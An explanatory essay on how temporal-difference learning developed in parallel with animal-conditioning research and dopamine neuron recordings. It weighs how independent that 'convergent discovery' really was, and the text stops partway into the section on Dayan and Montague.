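# Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors and Temporal-Difference Learning as Convergent Discovery

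## Prediction errors, dopamine and the claim of convergent discovery

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method for teaching a computer program to predict future reward. The program corrects each prediction using the one it makes a moment later, without waiting for the final outcome. Computer scientists, chiefly Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, published the method in the 1980s. In the 1990s, neuroscientists compared it with recordings from monkeys' brains and found that cells releasing the chemical dopamine behaved much like the error signal the algorithm uses to correct its predictions. People often call this match a convergent discovery, meaning that evolution and engineering arrived at the same solution separately. Some also draw conclusions from it about how hard it will be to reproduce the brain's other learning methods.

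The reward prediction error connects dopamine neurons to TD learning. It is the reward an animal or program received minus the reward it expected. The idea that such errors drive learning is older than TD learning and comes from psychologists' experiments on animals.

### Conditioning and blocking

Dogs salivate when they get food, but they have no inborn reason to salivate at the sound of a metronome. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov repeatedly started a metronome shortly before feeding a dog and measured the dog's saliva. The dog came to salivate at the sound. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. The animal learns that one event (the cue) predicts another (the outcome), and it does not have to do anything to earn the food. The outcome can also be unpleasant. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a much-studied experiment in which a tone precedes a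 puff of air to a rabbit's eye. The rabbit learns to close its inner eyelid before the puff arrives, and with practice the eyelid is most nearly shut when the puff is due.

In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin showed that repeatedly presenting a cue and an outcome close together in time does not fully explain how the two become associated.

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, worked with hungry rats that had learned to press a bar for food. While a rat was pressing, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended in a half-second electric shock. A rat that has learned to expect the shock stops pressing when the cue comes on. Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue made no difference, and a ratio near zero means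 the rat stopped almost completely.

One group of rats had eight trials in which noise and light came on together before the shock. When tested with the light alone, they scored 0.05, so they had learned to fear it. A second group had the same eight trials, but only after sixteen trials in which the noise alone came before the shock. These rats scored 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 scored by rats that had heard the noise before 24 shocks and had never seen the light until the test. The eight pairings of light and shock had no apparent effect on the second group. The earlier learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light, so the effect is called "blocking".

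Kamin's data ruled out his first guess, that the rats were too intent on the noise to notice the light. Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 froze less on the first trial with the light added than on the trial before, and only 17 froze more, so the rats had noticed that something was different. Kamin then made the shock four times as strong once he added the light to the noise, and the rats did learn about the light (0.14). Rats that had received the strong shock from the start did not differ reliably from the blocked group, so the learning depended on the change in the shock's strength rather than the strength itself.

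Kamin proposed that a shock produces learning only if it surprises the animal. The noise already fully predicted the ordinary shock, so the light added no information. A more sensitive test did find slight learning about the light, all of it from the first trial on which the light appeared. Kamin inferred that this trial had been mildly surprising, but admitted that the reasoning was circular because the evidence for the surprise was the rats' behavior itself. The proposal lacked a way to measure surprise independently of the result.

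### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner supplied one in 1972. In their rule each cue has an associative strength V, a number for how strongly the animal expects the outcome given that cue. After a trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α (R − V_total)

R is the size of the outcome, V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The original equation has separate rates for different cues and outcomes, so a bright light can gain strength faster than a dim one. The term in brackets is a prediction error, which is what happened minus what the animal expected.

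Blocking follows from the arithmetic. If the shock has size 1, training on the noise continues until the noise has a strength of 1. When a light with a strength of 0 is added, the total prediction is still 1, so the error is 0 and the light gains nothing. With a stronger shock, R goes up, the error becomes positive again, and both cues gain strength. A stranger result follows when two cues are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the usual single outcome. The total prediction is 2, the error is −1, and both cues should lose strength even though the outcome followed every time. Rescorla reported in 1970 that animals behave this way.

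Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, traced the rule's uses from verbal learning to social psychology and concluded that few models in experimental psychology had been as influential. Sutton and Barto point out that the rule is essentially the "least mean squares" method, a standard way of fitting a line to data by small corrections, which the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already published in 1960.

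The rule has two gaps that matter here. The first is that it does not represent time within a trial. It treats the whole trial as a single event and produces a single correction. Yet timing strongly affects how animals learn. A cue that starts together with the outcome, or after it, generally produces little or no learning. The rule also cannot account for the rabbit's well-timed blink.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule also fails to explain second-order conditioning. Pavlov described a dog that had already learned to salivate to the metronome. An assistant then showed it a black square, followed by the metronome, with no food. Within ten such trials the dog salivated at the sight of the square, which food had never followed. The Rescorla–Wagner formula instead gives the square a strength below zero, because the outcome is 0 and the metronome's strength makes the prediction positive, so the error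 is negative. The dog treated the metronome as though it were itself a kind of reward, which the rule doesn't allow for.

### Value and the temporal-difference error

TD learning fills both gaps by changing what the learner predicts. Time now runs in small steps, and at each step the learner is in some situation, or state. The quantity to learn is the value of that state, which is the total future reward the learner can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less:

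V = expected (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The r's are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much worth a reward loses for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 percent of its worth. *Learning to predict*, a chapter in Samuel Gershman's textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, also interprets γ as the chance of surviving each step. An animal with a 10 percent chance of dying at every step should discount future rewards with γ = 0.9, because it may not live to collect them.

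An endless sum looks like a hopeless thing to learn. What rescues it is that the sum contains a copy of itself. Everything after the first reward is the value of the next state, discounted by one step. So, if the estimates are right, the value of the current state should on average equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Whenever the two sides disagree, the difference is the temporal-difference error:

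δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

The learner then moves its estimate for the state it has just left by a fraction α of that error:

V(current) ← V(current) + αδ

Oddly, the target of the correction is partly another guess. Computer scientists call this bootstrapping. It works because the later guess draws on one more fact, whether a reward has just arrived. *Learning to predict* notes that with enough experience the simple version, which stores one value per state in a table, settles on the correct values. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the rule reduces to Rescorla and Wagner's.

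### A worked example

In an example trial, a cue comes first, then a wait, then a reward of 1. The example uses α = 0.5 and γ = 1 (no discounting), and all values start at 0. The trial ends with the reward, so the value of what comes next is 0.

The cue arrives without warning. The moments before it usually lead to nothing in particular, so their value stays at about 0. When the cue appears, the animal's expected reward rises from about 0 to the cue's current value, and that rise is the prediction error.

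On trial 1 nothing happens until the reward, which is wholly unexpected. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the wait rises to 0.5. On trial 2 the step from cue to wait already gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, since the wait now promises something, and the value of the cue goes up to 0.25. The reward is by now half expected and gives an error of only 0.5. The process continues like this:

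| Trial | Error at cue onset | Error from cue to wait | Error at reward | Value of cue afterwards | Value of wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After full learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward then omitted | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The error first occurs at the reward, then shrinks there and appears at the cue. Once learning is complete, the reward produces no error. If the reward then does not arrive, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

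Temporal-difference learning explains Pavlov's black square. Suppose the metronome already has a value of 1. The step from square to metronome then gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the same as a real reward of 1 would have given, and the square's value rises to 0.5. But no food follows the metronome, so its value falls on every trial, and by the third trial the square's value is falling too. Animals show the same rise and fall, which is one reason second-order conditioning is hard to demonstrate.

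Sutton and Barto describe a case in which the TD model predicted something no one had yet observed, which is more impressive than only reproducing known results. If the new cue in a blocking experiment begins earlier than the old one, the model predicts that blocking will fail and that, with further training, the old cue will lose strength to the new one. This is because the model's updates carry value backwards to the earliest reliable sign of the outcome. James Kehoe, Bernard Schreurs and Peter Graham tested the prediction on rabbits in 1987 and confirmed it.

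All of this depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook. The example gave the learner one state called "cue" and another called "wait". In a real trial nothing may change outside the animal during the wait, so the animal needs some internal way of telling one moment from the next. How a learner divides its experience into situations to which it can attach values is its state representation, and the TD equations do not supply one. Most TD models of dopamine have assumed a separate internal signal for every moment after a cue, as if the brain had a perfect stopwatch. Sutton and Barto consider that unrealistic as biology, though useful for seeing what the algorithm does. (It also means that a mismatch between the model and an animal may be the fault of the assumed states and not of the learning rule, which makes the model harder to refute.)

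### Dopamine neurons

Nerve cells, or neurons, carry signals as electrical pulses. When a pulse reaches the end of a neuron's output fiber, the neuron releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap, the synapse, to the next cell. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and these changes are a large part of the physical basis of learning.

Most neurons that release dopamine have their cell bodies in two clusters in the midbrain, the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area. Their fibers run forward, mostly to the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The densest connections go to the striatum, where most signals enter the basal ganglia. The fiber of a single dopamine neuron branches so widely that it makes roughly 500,000 synaptic contacts, which suits it to sending one message to many places at once.

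Dopamine neurons fire at a slow background rate, interrupted by bursts and pauses that last a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call these brief changes phasic dopamine, and the comparison with TD learning concerns only them. A burst represents a positive error, and because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, a pause can represent a negative one.

For decades the usual view was that dopamine signals reward itself. This view went back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever for electrical stimulation of certain places in the brain. Later work showed that stimulation was most effective where it excited dopamine pathways. If dopamine signaled reward, the neurons should burst at every reward, expected or not. If it signals the TD error, they should burst at a surprising reward, respond to the cue rather than the reward when the reward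 is fully predicted, and pause when a predicted reward fails to arrive. Most of the dopamine neurons in the monkey recordings followed the second pattern.

The wiring of the striatum also suggests a use for such a signal. The main cells there are covered in small spines. Fibers from the cortex, carrying information about what the animal sees, hears and does, make contact at the tip of a spine, and dopamine fibers make contact at its stem. In the algorithm's terms, the cortex would supply the current state, the strengths of the synapses between cortex and striatum would store the values, and dopamine would deliver δ, the correction. The fit is not exact, because the simplest TD rule changes a connection when its input is active and an error arrives, while the real synapses, according to *Learning to predict*, also require the receiving cell to be active. The chapter shows that a slightly different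 formula for value would add this third condition.

### The claim in three parts

People who speak of a convergent discovery here may be asserting up to three things, and they need different evidence.

1. The brain uses this algorithm. A resemblance between dopamine activity and the TD error is a start, but the claim also requires that the signal do the algorithm's work, changing the animal's predictions in the way that δ changes V. Specialists disagree about how well it stands. Sutton and Barto hold that TD errors characterize phasic dopamine well, despite some mismatches. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, expect that the field will either improve the TD account significantly or abandon it.

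2. Engineers reached the algorithm independently. Here the question is, independently of what? Sutton and Barto write that the theory grew up without any knowledge of the relevant properties of dopamine neurons. They also write that reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science to which TD learning belongs, took inspiration from psychologists' theories of learning, and Dudhabhate and Costa describe the algorithm as an extension of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Someone can know nothing about dopamine and still have learned a good deal from rats and rabbits.

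3. Therefore the brain's learning algorithms are easy for engineers to reach. This is an inference from one case to many, and a person could accept both of the other claims and still reject it. It depends on whether TD learning is typical of what the brain does or an unusually simple piece of it, and on how much of an animal's ability to learn comes from the error rule and how much from things the rule takes for granted, such as the state representation.

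## How engineers arrived at temporal-difference learning, 1954 to 1989

Between 1959 and 1988, at least five people or teams published methods close to TD learning. Some started from experiments on animals, others from board games or the mathematics of control, and several did not know about the rest. So whether "engineers" found the algorithm independently depends largely on which engineers one means.

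### Minsky and secondary reinforcement

The idea of a machine that learns from reward is about as old as the computer. *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* (Barto, 2019), a memoir of the field, quotes a 1948 report in which Alan Turing designed a "pleasure-pain system". The machine would try actions at random, keep them if pleasure followed and cancel them if pain followed. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had described animals in much the same way in 1911. Under his "law of effect", satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that brought it, and discomfort weakens that connection. For a 1954 doctoral thesis at Princeton, Marvin Minsky built a learning machine on this principle, from parts meant to resemble the modifiable connections between neurons.

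The law of effect is hard to apply when the reward comes late. A player who wins after forty moves has made some good ones and probably some bad ones, and cannot tell from the win alone which were which. Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem in a 1961 survey of artificial intelligence and proposed a remedy from animal psychology. Psychologists call a cue a secondary reinforcer if it has accompanied food so often that it now works as a reward itself, as the metronome did for Pavlov's dog when the black square came before it. Minsky suggested giving a machine an extra unit that would learn, by Pavlovian conditioning, which outside signals tend to accompany reward, and would issue its own reward when those signals appeared. If these rewards could also train the unit to respond to still earlier signals, the machine might work through a long chain of steps with no trainer present.

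This description already contains most of TD learning, but Minsky did not describe the conditioning process, so nobody could have programmed the unit from the text. He also warned that a unit that learns from its own output might come to value things that do not lead to reward, and he suspected that this difficulty was why such chains are so hard to demonstrate in lower animals. He was also not convinced that gradual, statistical learning of this kind should play a central role in artificial intelligence.

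### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, already had a working version of the idea. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of the advantage in pieces and sixteen other board features that the program picked from a list of 38.

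The program worked backward from the scored positions to the current one, assuming that it would always choose the move leading to the highest score and that its opponent would choose the move leading to the lowest. Samuel called the result the "backed-up" score. It was usually a better guide than the score the formula gave the current position directly, because it took several moves of play into account.

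Samuel used the better number to correct the worse one. At each move the program compared the backed-up score with the score it had saved at its previous move:

delta = backed-up score now − score saved at the previous move

Suppose the saved score was 4 and the backed-up score is 7. Delta is 3, so the earlier score was probably too low. Features that counted in the program's favor should have had more weight, and those that counted against it should have had less. Delta has the same form as the TD error, δ = r + γV(next) − V(current), with the reward r missing and γ equal to 1, and both rules move the earlier estimate toward the later one.

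Samuel's program kept a running record of how well the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. It set the weights from those correlations, in powers of 2, rather than changing each weight directly in proportion to delta.

A more serious difference is that nothing in the procedure tied the scores to winning. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, points out that the program never corrected the score of the last position to match the result of the game. A useless formula that gives every position the same score would make delta zero everywhere. Samuel partly guarded against this by fixing the weight on piece advantage, but the other weights could still cancel it out. The program sometimes got worse as it played against itself. Samuel found that setting the largest weight to zero usually got it improving again, and thought this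 moved the program away from a local optimum. Sutton suggests it may instead have moved the program away from formulas whose scores changed little during a game but had little to do with who won.

Samuel also needed something like a discount factor. Another part of the program stored positions with their backed-up scores. With two kings against one, nearly every path eventually leads to a win, so the scores gave no basis for choosing a shorter one. Samuel reduced each score slightly for every move it was backed up, and the program then took the quicker path to a win when ahead and delayed when behind.

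Samuel's checkers program could beat him after eight to ten hours of machine play. It built on Claude Shannon's 1950 proposal for a chess program and on a checkers program that Christopher Strachey had described in 1952. Samuel knew that other researchers hoped to train brain-like networks by reward and punishment, but he set that approach aside because he thought it far less efficient, given that the networks people could build then were much smaller than an animal's. He cited neither Minsky nor any experiment on conditioning. In 1961, Minsky pointed out that the program was doing something like secondary reinforcement.

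### The Widrow–Hoff coincidence

The least-mean-squares rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 was a way of training a simple pattern-recognition device. The device has inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a weight w. It multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with the correct answer z. Then it changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = α (z − total) xᵢ

This rule becomes a theory of conditioning if xᵢ is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and z is the size of the shock, R. The total is then V_total, the summed strength of the cues present. Each of those cues changes by α (R − V_total), and absent cues do not change. This is the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner rule with a single learning rate. Kamin's blocking is therefore an ordinary property of fitting a line to data.

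Widrow and Hoff wanted circuits that could classify patterns, while Rescorla and Wagner wanted to explain experiments such as Kamin's. Because their aims were so different, their arrival at the same rule is an earlier and perhaps cleaner case of convergence than the one with dopamine, although the engineering rule matched a psychological theory and not yet anything measured in a brain. The rule is also very simple. Correcting a weighted sum in proportion to its error is close to the first thing anyone would try, so it is less surprising that two groups found it than it would be for an intricate algorithm.

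Sutton writes the simplest TD rule as the Widrow–Hoff rule with the outcome z replaced by the learner's next prediction. An engineer could have made that change in 1961 without knowing anything about animal learning. But a device that learns to classify patterns is given the right answer immediately, so it doesn't have to learn from a delayed outcome. Barto adds that researchers often confused correcting errors with learning by trial and error. Widrow and Hoff compared their method to a boss looking for a better worker "by trial and error", although a trial-and-error learner is told only how well it did, not what it should have done. In 1954, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated a network that learned from reward, but their next paper was about pattern classification. For most of the 1960s and 1970s, few people in artificial intelligence worked on learning from reward.

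### Witten, Werbos and Holland

Control theorists, meanwhile, had a mathematical treatment of delayed reward that hardly anyone connected with learning. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a family of methods for finding the best series of decisions when each one affects later choices. These methods are based on what is now called the Bellman equation, which relates the values of successive states and also underlies TD learning. They solve the equation by calculation, which requires a complete description of the problem, including the probability that each action will lead to each state. In their best-known form they also work backward from the final state, which seems to rule them out for a learner that experiences events in order.

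Samuel was backing up scores from later positions to earlier ones in the same decade that Bellman developed dynamic programming. Barto reports finding no reference to Bellman in Samuel's publications or to Samuel in Bellman's, and thinks the most likely reason is that the two fields had too little contact.

Ian Witten applied learning to Bellman's kind of problem in a paper submitted in 1974 and published in 1977. His controller started without the probabilities and improved its estimates of discounted future reward as it went along, correcting each one using the full TD error, including both r and γ. Sutton credits Witten with being the first to propose this rule. The work grew out of STeLLA, a trial-and-error learning system that John Andreae had built in New Zealand. It seems to have borrowed only the general idea of trial-and-error learning from animals.

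Paul Werbos arrived at similar methods, which he called "heuristic dynamic programming", in a 1977 article on forecasting global crises and on models of intelligence. In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989), Barto, Sutton and Watkins name Werbos as the first person they knew of to suggest such algorithms as a form of dynamic programming. Barto describes the work as a separate line of research, parallel to the one in artificial intelligence. Werbos was also interested in brains and argued in 1987 that dynamic programming could help explain neural mechanisms, but his method came from Bellman's theory rather than from data on conditioning.

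John Holland started from evolution. His "classifier systems" consist of many simple rules that compete to act, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from successful ones. To decide which rules deserve credit, Holland used a scheme called the bucket brigade, which he published in full in 1986. Each rule has a strength and bids part of it for the right to act. A winning rule gives its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. Suppose rule A triggers rule B, B triggers C, and C receives a reward from the environment. C gains strength first. The next time, C makes a larger bid, which goes to B, and later A gains strength from B's larger bids.

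Sutton shows that in such a chain, a rule's strength behaves like a prediction of the eventual payoff and changes according to the difference between its own strength and the next rule's. But the bucket brigade gives credit to the rules that caused the next one to act, whereas TD learning gives credit to whatever came just before.

### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

The work that gave TD learning its name began in 1972, when Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, proposed that every neuron is a hedonist. In his theory, a neuron treats excitation as pleasure and inhibition as pain, and adjusts its connections to get more excitation and less inhibition, so that each neuron essentially follows the law of effect on its own.

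In the late 1970s the University of Massachusetts at Amherst hired Barto, then a postdoctoral researcher, for a project to assess whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing. Sutton joined later as a graduate student. The group read about the early history of machine learning, psychologists' theories of animal learning, and theories of how neurons might learn. Barto recalls concluding that artificial intelligence had mostly neglected learning by trial and error, and that Klopf's ideas deserved more work.

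Klopf contributed the conviction that reward-seeking mattered and a link to the large body of results on animal learning, but did not invent TD learning. Samuel's program had come closer, since a hedonistic neuron responds to the signals it receives, not to the difference between one prediction and the next. Sutton pursued the link to animal learning, and in reports written in 1978 described learning rules driven by changes between successive predictions. In 1981 Sutton and Barto published a model of classical conditioning that used such changes, in effect applying the Rescorla–Wagner rule across the successive moments of a trial.

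Sutton and Barto noticed their work's resemblance to Minsky's and Samuel's only afterward. Barto remembers being surprised that Sutton had improved on a central ingredient of Samuel's famous program. They came across Witten's paper in 1981, when they had nearly finished the system they published in 1983.

### Balancing a pole

In that system Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson applied the conditioning model to a control problem. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the learner has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right along a short track. The only feedback is a failure signal when the pole tips too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had written a learning program for this task in 1968. The task is a hard case for the law of effect because the push that caused a failure may have come many steps earlier.

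The 1983 system had two units that loosely resembled neurons. One, now known as the actor, held the policy and selected each push. The other, the critic, used a TD rule to learn how much failure to expect from the current position and motion of the cart and pole. If a push raised the critic's prediction of failure, the actor immediately received the change as a punishment. If a push lowered the prediction, the actor received the change as a reward. The actor therefore got feedback on every push without waiting for the pole to fall.

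The critic does the job of the unit that Minsky had left undescribed. Barto and colleagues make this connection themselves by calling the critic's signals "secondary reinforcers". The learning rule came from a model of conditioning. Engineers supplied the task and the word "critic", which Widrow and two colleagues had used in 1973 when they wrote about learning "with a critic" instead of a teacher.

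### Sutton's general method

Sutton's 1988 paper studied TD learning on its own, leaving out actions and treating only prediction. All earlier versions had been parts of larger programs, and Sutton says that nobody had a theoretical understanding of why they worked. The paper's main example is a weather forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, a TD learner immediately raises its predictions for days like Monday, while a conventional learner waits until Saturday to see whether it rains.

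The proof of equivalence rests on a small piece of algebra. The error in an early prediction is the sum of all the later changes of mind. Suppose the forecasts are 50 percent on Monday, 75 on Tuesday and 90 on Friday, and on Saturday it rains, which counts as 100. Monday's error was 50 points, and

50 = (75 − 50) + (90 − 75) + (100 − 90)

A learner can therefore correct Monday's forecast step by step, as each change happens, and get exactly the same result as the Widrow–Hoff rule without storing the whole week and doing all the arithmetic on Saturday. For sequences of up to M steps, this often requires only one M-th of the memory and computing speed.

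Sutton then multiplied the correction by a number λ (lambda), from 0 to 1, for each step back in time. With λ = 1, every earlier prediction gets the full correction, as in the weather example. With λ = 0, only the latest prediction changes, as in the worked example of the cue and the reward. Only λ = 1 reproduces the Widrow–Hoff rule, and lower values can perform better.

Suppose a board game player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to a position that has nearly always lost, and then wins by luck. A conventional learner would conclude from the win that the unfamiliar position is good, while a TD learner would mark it as bad because it led to a bad position. The player's long experience of the losing position is better evidence than one lucky game. Sutton proved that, in simple cases, TD predictions converge on the correct ones. He also proved that, in such cases, one TD method learns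 the best predictions a limited set of data allows if it goes through the data repeatedly.

The paper contains little psychology. Its examples are weather, elections, chess and speech recognition, and conditioning appears mainly in a list of related work and in the last paragraph, where Sutton suggests that animals may be using a TD method. Someone who read only this paper would think the algorithm was much more independent of animal research than it was.

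Sutton and Barto presented the algorithm to psychologists in a 1990 chapter, *Time-Derivative Models of Pavlovian Reinforcement*, following a shorter version in 1987. They had first developed the model as a neuron-like unit for learning networks, and now analyzed it as a theory of how animals learn. The idea that a learned prediction can itself act as a reward had come from psychology, and work on control had redefined it as a prediction of the discounted sum of future rewards.

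### Watkins and dynamic programming

The algorithm still lacked a theory of action. Chris Watkins supplied one. He had left Cambridge without a doctorate after failing to turn Jean Piaget's theory of child development into mathematics. In his online memoir, *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, Watkins describes being bored at a machine-learning workshop in California in 1987 and interrupting a speaker to ask about animal learning. The speaker replied that it had "all been done". During the coffee break, Sutton came over, said he liked the question, and gave Watkins some papers, including the one on pole-balancing.

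Watkins read it on the flight home. The algorithm worked, but it seemed to him unrelated to any other theory, like "a new small island that had risen by itself out of the ...". In the library at Philips, where he worked, he found a 1962 textbook by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus and realized that it contained the missing framework. Bellman assumed that the decision-maker knew the whole problem in advance. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal or agent inside the problem had to discover it one state at a time.

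Barto and colleagues published the answer in 1989. For a learner with a fixed policy, the Bellman equation reads

V(current) = expected reward + γ × (average of V over the possible next states)

Computing the gap between the two sides of the equation requires the expected reward and the probability of each next state. An animal does not know these, but it does receive one actual reward and arrive in one actual next state. Using these in place of the averages turns the gap into the TD error. A single experience is a noisy substitute for an average, but if the learner makes only small corrections, the noise evens out over many visits. By moving forward through experience repeatedly, the learner can therefore estimate the values that Bellman's method calculates by working backward.

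Watkins's May 1989 thesis, for which Barto was the external examiner, also introduced Q-learning, a method related to TD learning. Q-learning stores a value for each action in each state, so a learner can choose an action by comparing the values.

### How much came from animals

In *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, Sutton (1992) wrote that all of reinforcement learning could be regarded as simply the "reverse engineering of certain psychological learning processes", and gave secondary reinforcement as an example. The remark was made in passing, and Sutton also credited Samuel, control theory and Holland's work on the same page. But Sutton was well placed to know, and had little to gain by making the invention sound less original. The remark also fits the record of what Sutton and Barto were reading between 1978 and 1981. Their version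 of the algorithm was therefore only weakly independent of research on animal behavior.

There is very strong evidence, however, that engineers developed TD learning independently of dopamine recordings. Witten submitted a complete TD rule in 1974, and Sutton's general paper appeared in 1988. The experiments that established the match with dopamine activity ran from the late 1980s through the 1990s, and according to Barto, the algorithms drew on no knowledge of dopamine neurons. The animal data that Sutton and Barto used concerned responses such as blinking and salivation. Klopf's theory was about neurons, but it treated every neuron as a separate pleasure-seeker, which is nearly the opposite of a small group of cells sending one error signal to many others. Barto says that the dopamine findings do not directly support Klopf's theory.

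These two kinds of independence are partly linked, because the brain produces the behavior. A theory built to reproduce conditioning is more likely to match the brain process behind it, so the later match was less of a coincidence than the phrase "convergent discovery" suggests. How this affects the inference about reaching other brain algorithms is a separate question. Still, the behavior left much about the brain's mechanism undetermined. For example, a rabbit's blink does not imply that the prediction error should appear as a burst of firing, or that one type of cell should carry it.

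Four routes to temporal-difference learning look separate: Samuel's, Witten's, Werbos's, and Sutton and Barto's. They had three starting points, because Witten and Werbos both worked on the kind of problem Bellman studied. Watkins's route was not separate, because he started from the 1983 paper. Holland's probably wasn't either, since Sutton writes that the bucket brigade took its key idea from Samuel. Sutton says the same about TD methods, but by Barto's account he and Sutton saw the connection only afterward.

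Two of those starting points, games and control theory, owed little to animals. But Samuel's version had no term for reward and could end up with useless formulas, so the work on games did not produce the full algorithm. Only control theory led to the complete error term without help from conditioning experiments, and few people noticed when it did. This count of independent routes depends largely on missing citations and on the recollections of Sutton and Barto, who are both the field's founders and its main historians. They have consistently given priority to other people, which counts in their favor.

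## The monkey recordings and the match of 1996 and 1997

Wolfram Schultz, a neurophysiologist at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, began studying dopamine neurons because of Parkinson's disease, which destroys most of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Patients then move slowly and have trouble starting to move, so Schultz's laboratory looked for a link between the firing of these neurons and movement. They found only a weak one, but while looking they came across the neurons' responses to reward.

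### From movement to reward

In an early experiment, lights and sounds signaled a monkey to prepare for an arm movement, but the dopamine neurons responded to none of them. Their firing rose only slowly and moderately around the time of the movement. Schultz (1986), in *Responses of Midbrain Dopamine Neurons to Behavioral Trigger Stimuli in the Monkey*, therefore tried a simpler task. A monkey rested its hand on a key in front of a closed box. After 15 to 40 seconds, the door sprang open with a loud tone, and the monkey quickly reached in for a small piece of apple.

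Of 128 neurons, 70 fired a short burst when the door opened. The burst kept time with the door and not with the arm. Only 11 neurons fired faster when the food reached the mouth. In a variation of the task, most neurons also responded to the door of a second box, which never held food and which the monkey did not reach for. Schultz concluded that the neurons had to do with "behavioral reactivity", roughly an animal's readiness to respond quickly to events. (In hindsight there is another reading, because the second door opened about two seconds before the food box did and so gave warning of it.)

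Each day Schultz lowered a fine metal electrode into the midbrain and recorded the impulses of one cell at a time. The recordings could not prove that a cell released dopamine, so he judged by its position, its slow firing and the unusual length of its impulses. In some cells he also checked that apomorphine, a drug known to quiet dopamine neurons, reduced the firing.

Romo and Schultz (1990), in *Dopamine Neurons of the Monkey Midbrain*, tested whether the neurons help to start movements. They left the food box open but covered it so that the monkey couldn't see inside, and gave no signal. The monkey reached in whenever it liked and typically found food in about 70 percent of trials. Only 12 percent of 104 neurons became more active before the reach, and their activity rose slowly and moderately. But 84 percent of 154 neurons fired a burst when the monkey's hand touched food. They did not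 do so when the hand touched the bare wire that normally held the food, or searched an empty box.

In other sessions the opening door was again the signal to reach. Of 86 neurons, 77 percent fired when the door opened and did not respond to the touch of food. The food was the same in both cases, but in these sessions the monkey had warning of it. Romo and Schultz attributed the responses to "motivational arousal".

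Tomas Ljungberg, Paul Apicella and Schultz reported in 1992 how the response of dopamine neurons changes as a monkey learns a task. When a light came on, the monkey had to press a lever, and a drop of juice followed half a second later. At first the neurons responded to the juice, but once the monkey had mastered the task, they responded to the light instead. After very long training, the response to the light became much weaker too.

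The same three researchers then trained two monkeys on a series of harder tasks, with two levers and two lights. An instruction light showed which lever would bring juice, and a trigger light told the monkey when to move. *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli* (Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg, 1993) reports recordings from 239 neurons during these tasks. While the monkeys were learning, 19 of 76 neurons responded to the juice, compared with only 14 of 163 after the monkeys had learned.

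Monkeys sometimes pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, and the recordings from these trials mattered a great deal later. The experimenters had enough of these trials to analyze nine of the neurons that normally fired when the juice arrived. All nine fired less, by 59 percent on average, at the time when the juice would have come, even though no light or sound marked that moment.

The other result was that only 3 of 35 neurons responded to the trigger light when it came exactly one second after the instruction light. When the wait varied unpredictably between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, 36 of 73 responded.

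Schultz and Mirenowicz (1994), in *Importance of unpredictability for reward responses in primate dopamine neurons*, mainly asked when dopamine neurons respond to reward. The neurons fired in response to juice that came without warning and to juice given during learning, but stopped responding to it when a sound reliably came first.

All this looks like a prediction error to a reader who knows TD learning, but it did not to the experimenters in 1993. Schultz and colleagues wrote that dopamine neurons "do not encode representational processes", such as the expectation of reward, because the neurons returned to their background rate between the instruction and the trigger. Cells in the striatum and the frontal cortex keep firing through such waits, as one would expect of cells that maintain a representation.

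### The theorists

Peter Dayan and Read Montague were then postdoctoral researchers with Terrence Sejnowski at the Salk Institute in San Diego. Agüera y Arcas recounts in *What Is Intelligence?* that when they saw the results from Schultz's group, they realized dopamine was behaving like the error signal of TD learning. Dayan was well prepared to see this because he had published a mathematical paper in 1992 on when TD predictions converge on the right values.

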